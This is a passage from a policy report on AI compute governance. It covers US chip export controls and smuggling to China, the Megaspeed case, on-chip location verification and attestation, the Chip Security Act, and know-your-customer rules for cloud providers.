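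The controls that depend on allies have the weakest legal basis. CSIS found that no allied country has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that the European Union and its members have no counterpart to the Entity List. Many allied controls follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that can add an item only if all its members, including Russia, consent. An addition can take up to three years. Allies can act outside the agreement, as the Dutch and Japanese did, so CSIS partly attributes their slower pace to limited enforcement capacity and willingness.

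### The current position on sales to China

The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls since 2022. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for large quantities of chips. The rule also placed controls on the weights, or learned parameters, of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

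Sales to China became easier over the same period. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026, BIS began to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply requirements, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The policy excludes Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

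The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. That is almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had restricted eight months earlier. The H200 still fell under the stricter paragraph, but BIS had become more willing to grant a licence for it. The amount of compute that will reach China in a given year therefore depends on licensing policy, which an administration can change in weeks. Nvidia's market share and the technical thresholds are poor predictors of that amount.

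### How much smuggling takes place

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate, from CNAS in 2025, is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

Prosecutions give only a partial view of chip smuggling. The Department of Justice (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. In the largest case with a publicly known value, prosecutors accused three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. One of the three pleaded guilty in October 2026. In a separate case, prosecutors accuse a California business owner of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers,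 according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

If the whole $2.5 billion had been spent on chips, it would have bought roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100s at 2024 prices, or about 150,000 H100-equivalents in the form of the newer B300, which costs less per unit of computing power. The true figure would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts. Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. A single scheme of this size could add up to 15 per cent to China's recorded stock, while amounting to less than 1 per cent of the world's. Smuggling on this scale would barely affect a regulator trying to cover most of the world's compute, but it matters a good deal to one trying to keep compute from a particular country.

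### Megaspeed and the vendor's own checks

Export controls rely on vendors to investigate customers before the government knows anything about them. The most closely examined case is Megaspeed, a neocloud that Alice Huang founded in Singapore in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its founding, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

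Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two committees of the House of Representatives on 2 December 2026 that the company's review of Megaspeed "did not find any red flags". AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reported from the transcript that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns. A new company can't be expected to have much revenue, so the main things to investigate were its owners and the source of its money. Under the rules, a Chinese parent would have changed whether the sale needed a licence.

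The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. According to the Department of Justice, investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. Teter testified that he ordered the block after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia inspect its Malaysian sites. Nvidia did not tell the government about the decision. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang.

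The United States blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. American companies now need a licence to deal with Megaspeed and six related firms, and BIS is likely to refuse applications (Liang 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*).

Whether Megaspeed sent chips to China remains in dispute. Reuters reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The records included a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 more, both involving Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power from overseas data centres. The records do not show hardware reaching China. Earlier American rules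 did not fully cover Chinese companies that rented chips abroad.

Other evidence raises more suspicion of physical diversion. Soeriaatmadja (2026) reported in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* that police, acting on an FBI request, found empty server racks and no AI chips at the subsidiary. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will contest Apex's own blacklisting. Teter said he still did not know of any diversion by Megaspeed.

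Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the same House committees on 1 December and the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He now told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. Asked about the customers of companies that rent out computing power, he replied that "obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

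The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority, listed things Huang did not know or recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done and why it had stopped selling. Huang said Teter was responsible for those checks. He has also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, an executive of a major customer, who is not related to him. Some US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information.

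Nvidia maintains that it complied with the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

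Nvidia blocked Megaspeed long before the government did. The company told the Financial Times that Megaspeed was not then on the Entity List or the subject of an "is informed" letter, as Gioino (2026) noted in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*. The government had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting it sooner. But Nvidia's block came only a month after investigators asked for its records, so it is weak evidence that the company's own checks would have been enough.

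A vendor also has little incentive to examine its customers more closely. It loses revenue if it refuses a customer, and its legal exposure depends largely on what it knew. American rules treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but prosecutors may struggle to tell avoidance from an ordinary, shallow review. Nvidia's handling of licensed H200 sales points to a similar weakness. According to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), Teter, the lawyer, said he knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where those chips had ended up. He also said that a senior Commerce official had asked him to help draft the terms of sale, and that he had passed prospective buyers' edits on to Washington.

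In the Megaspeed case, the vendor and the regulator each held part of the evidence for months without sharing it, though one customer can't establish how Nvidia treats all the others. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on export controls, and introduced software to help locate its chips. Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The new licence requirements for Southeast Asia partly reflect that argument, because BIS will now examine many of these buyers before the chips ship.

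### What an export control leaves alone

Even if perfectly enforced, these rules would not cover most AI compute, because 72 per cent of it has gone to the United States since 2022. At most, the rules on finished chips can determine who receives the other 28 per cent. The exclusion for American-owned buyers in the five newly restricted countries reduces that share further.

An American developer can buy 100,000 H100s without applying to BIS. It does not have to tell the agency what model it will train on them, whether it has tested the model for dangerous abilities, or who will use it. Export rules restrict some uses abroad, including weapons programmes and advanced chip production, but they were not written to supervise how a domestic laboratory develops AI.

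The United States could still affect domestic developers by restricting the chip supply chain. If it stopped TSMC from making AI chips, American companies would run short as well as Chinese ones. But the shortage would affect careful and reckless developers alike, along with hospitals, universities and other buyers of the same chips. To treat American developers differently according to how they use their compute, the government would need some control over the chips after they are sold, or over the companies that run them.

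## Controls built into chips

An export control is much less effective once a chip has shipped, but some controls built into the chip can keep working. On-chip mechanisms, also called hardware-enabled mechanisms, report or limit where or how someone uses a chip. They can be part of the hardware, the firmware that starts and runs it, or software that the owner installs alongside it. Other industries already use them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

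For AI chips, the main designs range from a finished product to ideas that still need research.

| Mechanism | What it can show or enforce | Works on chips already sold? | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The chip was within a certain distance of a known server | Yes, through a software or firmware update, if the chip can sign messages | Working demonstrations on H100s; limited commercial use |
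| Remote attestation | The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Yes, on recent models | Commercial product |
| Operating licence | The chip slows or stops when its permission runs out | Only if the maker can add a secure lock by update | Proposal |
| Workload report or limit | How much compute a job used, or how many chips can work closely together | Mostly no | Proposal and early research |

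### Locating a chip by timing its replies

GPS is a poor way to locate an AI chip, because the signals often fail to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals time a message instead. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of "landmark" servers in known data centres around the world. A landmark sends a message to the chip, the chip replies, and the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them.

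The chip proves its identity by signing its reply with a secret cryptographic key. The landmark sends a new random number each time, and only that key can produce a valid signature for that number, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless. The method depends on the key staying secret inside the chip.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the landmark is at most:

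d ≤ (300 × t) / 2 = 150t kilometres

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore checks the location of a chip that a Malaysian company bought. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, or on the Chinese mainland, which is further. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away. Shanghai is within that range, but the chip may still be in Malaysia on a slow connection, so the check can't establish which country it is in.

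Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, and routers and the signature itself add time, so the calculated limit is normally well above the true distance. The landmarks therefore need to be close to the chips. Even then, Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A limit of 32 kilometres corresponds to a round trip of about a fifth of a millisecond, and is enough to identify the country almost anywhere but not to distinguish between data centres in the same city.

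Estimates of the cost of verifying chips' locations vary, but all are small compared with the value of the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a purely software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later estimate from the same institute, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, assumes 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The demonstration on H100s used rented Google cloud servers, so a working system might need fewer new ones. The upper figure of $12.5 million is about 0.01 per cent of the roughly $102 billion that Nvidia earned from AI computing products in the year to January 2025.

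Investigating the results of location checks costs more than running them, because a chip that does not respond may be in China but may also be broken, switched off or still in a warehouse. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compared location methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It recommended a central system of timed pings, with physical inspections to investigate suspicious results. It predicted that the system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warned that the debate had given too little attention to the shortcomings of location checks.

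Officials would also need to know where each chip is supposed to be, so IAPS suggests a central chip registry. CSET wants a single body to track each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times, because relying on each successive owner to report separately creates more opportunities for non-compliance.

Location verification helps to enforce a rule about which country a chip may be in, but it gives no information about a customer who connects from somewhere else. The chips in Indonesia that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used remotely would have passed even a perfect location check, because they were where they were supposed to be.

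### Attestation and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

A location check requires the chip to prove its identity to a distant verifier, which it can do cryptographically through remote attestation. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes remote attestation as a security feature already present on advanced chips. The same feature can show whether anyone has altered the chip's firmware.

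Nvidia offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of data-centre chips. The service is mainly a maintenance tool. An operator installs a small program, or agent, on each server, and the agent sends Nvidia's cloud service a stream of data about temperature, power use, faults and how busy the chips are. The operator can view the results for one site or its whole fleet. The agent is open source, so customers can check what it collects, and Nvidia says it cannot change a server's settings.

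The integrity check runs daily or on demand. The agent takes measurements from the chip, which signs them using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The agent then sends them over a secure channel to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares the measurements with reference values Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail.

A pass shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with known firmware. It does not show who is using the chip or what it is computing. Nvidia's technical description of the service does not describe a way to measure location, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service combines communication delays with data from the servers to judge whether chips are at authorised sites.

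Fleet Intelligence can attest Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not the older Hopper chips. Hopper chips include the H100 and the H200, which is the most powerful Nvidia chip that the United States currently licenses for China. The H100 demonstrations suggest that the limit is in Nvidia's service, since those chips can already prove their identity.

The service also covers a small share of Nvidia's chips. EconoTimes puts the total at more than 100,000. Nvidia had shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 would be about 1.4 per cent of them, and a smaller share of the total shipped to date. Nvidia described the service as optional when it announced the software in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires cloud start-ups outside the United States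 to use it. The operator installs the agent, and Nvidia receives reports only while the operator keeps it running, so any duty to submit to the checks has to come from a contract or a law.

### Operating licences and workload limits

Location checks and attestation provide information, while an operating licence would let the seller block a chip's use after the sale. In the version that CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip needs a valid licence to run and uses up that licence as it performs operations. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains another.

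A licence for 5.1 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations would last an H100 about 30 days at full load or 60 days at half load. The chip can count its own operations without a network connection. A licence could instead expire on a fixed date, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not alter.

With this design, a government could shut down an existing data centre by telling the issuer not to renew the centre's licences, which no export control can do today. CNAS adds that regular renewal would make owners install security updates. The power to withhold renewal also creates a serious risk for honest customers, who would lose their computing capacity if the issuer made a mistake, suffered a cyberattack or came under political pressure in a dispute that didn't involve them.

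Some chip companies already sell licences that can switch particular features on or off remotely, but a lock on the whole chip has to withstand much more determined attacks. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms are generally not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. An AI chip's owner may keep it in a private building for years. In 2024, CNAS therefore considered country-level location checks ready for immediate use, but recommended more research before anyone relied on mechanisms with higher stakes.

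Workload limits would restrict what a customer can do with chips it legitimately holds. One proposal would limit the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, while many other jobs run well on small groups. If only 256 chips could work closely together, a training run that takes 20,000 chips five months would take more than 32 years at the same efficiency.

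The H800 shows how hard it is to choose a limit on connections between chips, since DeepSeek trained R1 on it despite its slower link. A cap on the number of connected chips would be much stricter than a modest cut in link speed, but better methods of training across loosely connected groups of chips would make it less effective. CNAS proposes letting the exporter adjust the limit after the sale. The cap would barely restrict inference, which often needs far fewer chips for each copy of a model.

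Chips could also report on workloads without limiting them. Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. CNAS suggests that a similar design could let a developer prove how much compute it had used, or what type of data it had trained on, without handing over the code or the data. With such a report, an official who has found a data centre could learn something about what its chips are training, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

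In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with worrying capabilities, and said it might exempt chips with such hardware from parts of the export controls. CNAS recommended making this a firm incentive, so that vendors could develop the features knowing they would gain easier access to foreign markets.

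### The Chip Security Act

Congress has focused on verifying where chips are located. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and that July the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

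The committee's text would require the Commerce Department to make exporters secure advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip. The requirement would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it could cover a chip already abroad if it later changes hands, but apparently not one that stays where it is.

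The Chip Security Act's definition of a mechanism is broad enough to include periodic audits and inventories as well as hardware, firmware and software. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce could choose any one of these. The Act could therefore become law without adding a new function to any chip. Rehman, who quotes the text but disclaims legal expertise, also objects that the bill does not require inspections to be random. An audit on an announced date is weaker evidence of where the chips are during the rest of the year.

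The committee also gave Commerce more time than the original bill had.

| Duty | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Require companies to report failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
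| Require stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until December 2030. Another provision would allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Without a record of this kind, location checks would be much harder to interpret.

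The semiconductor industry has mainly objected that the technology is unproven. In July 2025, trade associations asked for a full review of its technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that the associations wanted proof that the technology works at global scale while opposing the deployment that could provide it.

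Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act and a former physicist who has designed computer chips, says Nvidia was more positive in private. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that he told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had reacted to the proposed safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Still, his account fits what Nvidia did next. Less than three weeks after the interview, it began requiring some customers to use chip-tracking software, which would make little sense if it thought tracking was infeasible.

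An article in Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale, because chips end up inside servers, in facilities with several layers of ownership, where a location means little without context. This objection is weak against signed pings, since the key is in the chip and works in any server, but it does help make the case for a registry. A ping can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not whether its current owner had permission to have it there.

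The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congressional leaders had needed only his approval to attach the Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the final text of this year's bill had not appeared by 4 December.

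Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act addresses only the first aim. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

### Why the designs depend on a few vendors

Each vendor has to build these functions into its own products. Nvidia's attestation service relies on Nvidia's certificates and on reference values for Nvidia's firmware, so it cannot check an AMD chip or a Google TPU. Each additional chip designer adds more keys to protect, more firmware to update and another security review. Common standards, which CNAS recommends, would let one verification service read reports from several vendors, but someone would still have to test each design for flaws.

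The coverage of a mechanism is the sum of each vendor's contribution:

Coverage = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

An on-chip mechanism's coverage is the sum, across vendors, of each vendor's share of the world's AI compute multiplied by the fraction of its compute that takes part. Nvidia had 65 per cent of the compute sold up to the end of 2025. If half of that took part and no other vendor did, the mechanism would cover 32.5 per cent. Full participation by Nvidia and Google would raise coverage to 83 per cent. Huawei's share would stay outside any American scheme, because the United States has no practical way to make Huawei install the mechanism.

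The Chip Security Act would cover much less compute than these totals suggest, since it applies to chips abroad and 72 per cent of compute has gone to the United States. Covering American data centres would require a separate law or the vendors' agreement, but the mechanism would be technically the same, since a signed ping works as well in Virginia as in Malaysia.

Concentration also gives a few companies control over the evidence. Nvidia makes the chips, holds the keys that sign their certificates, runs the attestation service and profits from the customers it is checking. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers. This would stop a vendor from quietly ignoring a failed check. The organisation would still rely on the vendor to put the right keys in the right chips, so it would also need access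 to the vendor's design and manufacturing records.

The conflict is sharper when one company both designs and runs a chip. Google's parent, Alphabet, reportedly already tracks its TPUs across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, which suggests the technology is practical at large scale. But if Google controls the chip, the key, the server and the report, outsiders learn only what Google chooses to disclose. This hardly matters for theft, since Google wants to know about missing chips as much as anyone does, but it matters a great deal for a limit on Google's own training runs, because the company would be certifying its own compliance.

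Outsiders could use independent landmarks to check where a TPU is, and inspectors could compare the chips in a building with TSMC's and Broadcom's production records. Workload reports are harder to verify from outside. An independent reviewer would have to examine the hardware and firmware that produce them, and a company that both designs and operates the chips has more opportunity to change either one later.

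### Would tracking drive buyers away?

Critics of tracking argue that foreign customers will avoid chips subject to US government control. If enough customers switched to Chinese suppliers, the United States would lose the market position that gives it influence.

This argument gained some support in July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or "kill switches" and that building them in would be a mistake. Transformer reported that the Chip Security Act, then only a bill, appeared to have fuelled the Chinese concerns. The proposal therefore created a commercial problem for Nvidia before it imposed any legal duty. The episode is poor evidence of how buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would react, because China was also trying to expand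 domestic production and so had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips.

Supporters of the Act reply that a location check is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It gives an approximate distance and does not expose the customer's data. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that the 2025 draft avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an even less intrusive design, in which neighbouring machines confirm one another's presence. This shows that a group has stayed together without revealing where it is.

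Buyers also have few alternatives. The Act would apply to Nvidia, AMD and every other exporter of advanced American chips, so a customer who refused tracking would have to turn to a supplier such as Huawei, whose chips lag well behind in quality and volume. The objection will be stronger if that gap closes. CNAS argues that today's blanket controls already encourage foreign companies to remove American firms from their supply chains, and that reliable on-chip checks could reduce this pressure by letting officials approve sales they would otherwise block. If tracking is the only way to get Blackwell chips, a customer may well accept it.

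These replies work for location checks and attestation, which only provide information, but not for the operating licences that Foster plans to propose. A chip that stops working when an American authority withholds its licence would have the kind of kill switch that Nvidia told China its products did not contain.

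## Rules for cloud providers and AI developers

A cloud provider can end a customer's access to its chips without any lock built into the hardware. A government can use this power by putting legal duties on the provider. It can also put legal duties on the developer that trains the model, whether the developer rents or owns its chips.

Regulators can get evidence from a company other than the AI developer by placing duties on cloud providers. They can also place duties on developers to cover things a provider never sees, such as safety tests and release plans.

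### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with banks and airlines, which already apply government rules to their customers. An airline checks passengers' identities, keeps records and refuses boarding when the rules require it. Their proposal gives compute providers four roles that apply only to the few customers with enough compute to train or run frontier models.

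| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects premises, hardware and networks against theft of models | Good against opportunistic attackers, inadequate against state-backed ones |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on who customers are and how much compute they use | High; providers already do this |
| Verifying | Checks a customer's identity, type of work and compute use | Likely for large jobs |
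| Enforcing | Slows, pauses or ends a customer's access | High for a whole account; not yet possible for one model without seeing code or data |

A provider could hold most of its records until a government official asks for them under existing legal powers, and volunteer a report only in defined cases, such as a very large training run. Heim and colleagues also separate verification from enforcement. A provider that finds a discrepancy could report it and let a regulator decide how to respond, and a regulator could order a provider to cut off a customer based on intelligence the provider never had.

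### What the records show

Providers already hold customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses they connect from. Customers supply much of this information themselves and can falsify it. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, in which a bank investigates who ultimately owns a high-risk client. Investigating every cloud customer this way would be far too expensive, but few customers rent tens of thousands of AI chips.

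Billing records are harder to falsify because the provider assigns the machines and measures the time. They show which chips a customer rented, how many, and for how long. Providers also monitor power use and network traffic to keep their equipment working. A large training run in 2024 typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic between them and little outside traffic. Inference produces a different pattern because it responds to user requests.

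Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which describes more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that classifiers would be as accurate in commercial data centres, because researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware.

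Even a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate might not be good enough. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are training runs it must report, and its classifier mislabels 5 per cent of those runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 of the others, so about five in six reports would be false. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing, check the declarations against the measurements, and investigate before telling a regulator.

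Even then, a provider could tell an agency that a customer had probably trained a very large model in March, but not whether the model was good at designing viruses.

### Estimating training compute

Most rules that single out powerful models use the number of operations in training. For a run on one type of chip, the estimate is:

C = N × P × U × T

N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak operations per second, U is the fraction of that peak the run achieves (its utilisation), and T is the duration in seconds.

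Take a customer who trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit rate. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds. If utilisation is 40 per cent:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵

The run barely exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Small changes in the assumptions can put it below the threshold.

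| Assumption | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 16-bit, 35% utilisation | 0.90 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 16-bit, 100% utilisation | 2.56 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 2.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

From the chip-hours on the bill, 7.2 million in this case, the provider can calculate the most compute the customer could have used, which Heim and colleagues call the theoretical compute budget. It can refine this figure by reading the counters inside the chips that record how much work they do, or by estimating the chips' activity from power use. This gives a better estimate of the customer's total compute, but only an upper limit for any one model, because the customer might have trained five smaller ones.

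At 40 per cent utilisation, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations corresponds to about 70 million H100-hours. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. By the same calculation, however, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach the threshold in the same time at the same utilisation.

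These thresholds are low compared with the total compute now available. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the customer in the example needed only 0.05 per cent of them for a month to pass 10²⁵. As chips become more plentiful, a fixed threshold covers more developers, including many well behind the frontier.

### Know-your-customer rules since 2023

In October 2023 no law required American cloud providers to verify who was renting advanced AI compute. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the United States adapt banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, an idea Microsoft had also put forward. Above a set level of compute, providers would verify customers, keep records and report any customer who matched the government's high-risk profiles. The Commerce Department would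 build the expertise to run the scheme, and the United States would press other countries to adopt similar rules.

The threshold would be a total number of operations, because providers can calculate this from the chip-hours they already bill. It would need regular revision. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but growth in ordinary AI use is a reason to raise it, to spare developers who pose little risk.

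Egan and Heim preferred know-your-customer (KYC) rules to banning Chinese customers from American clouds. They expected American companies to lose market share under a ban while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. KYC would let the government block particular customers and revise those decisions later.

The US proposal of January 2024 was broader, because it began as a measure against hackers. A presidential order of January 2021 had told the Commerce Department to deal with foreigners who rented American servers for cyberattacks, and President Biden's order of October 2023 added AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covered both. American providers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer training a large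 model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce could also restrict accounts linked to particular foreigners or countries.

Many of the objections concerned the identity checks. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is the rental of basic computing capacity.) According to The Record, cloud companies complained of enormous costs and said that sophisticated attackers would pass the checks with fake identities.

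These are good objections to checking everyone who rents a small server, but they are weaker against a scheme for frontier AI, where a fake company would have to pass a proper investigation while spending tens of millions of dollars. The 2024 proposal applied one rule to small and very large customers alike, so the weaker case for universal checks may have reduced support for checking very large customers, where the case is stronger.

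The proposal then stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order behind the AI training reports. The identity checks rest separately on the 2021 order and the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which Trump has extended to April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers in spring 2026, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*.

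The same article describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. Amazon could have known who its customer was, but no rule required it to tell anyone, and the case came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that Chinese users may rent 670,000 H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, which would add about 60 per cent to China's advanced AI compute.

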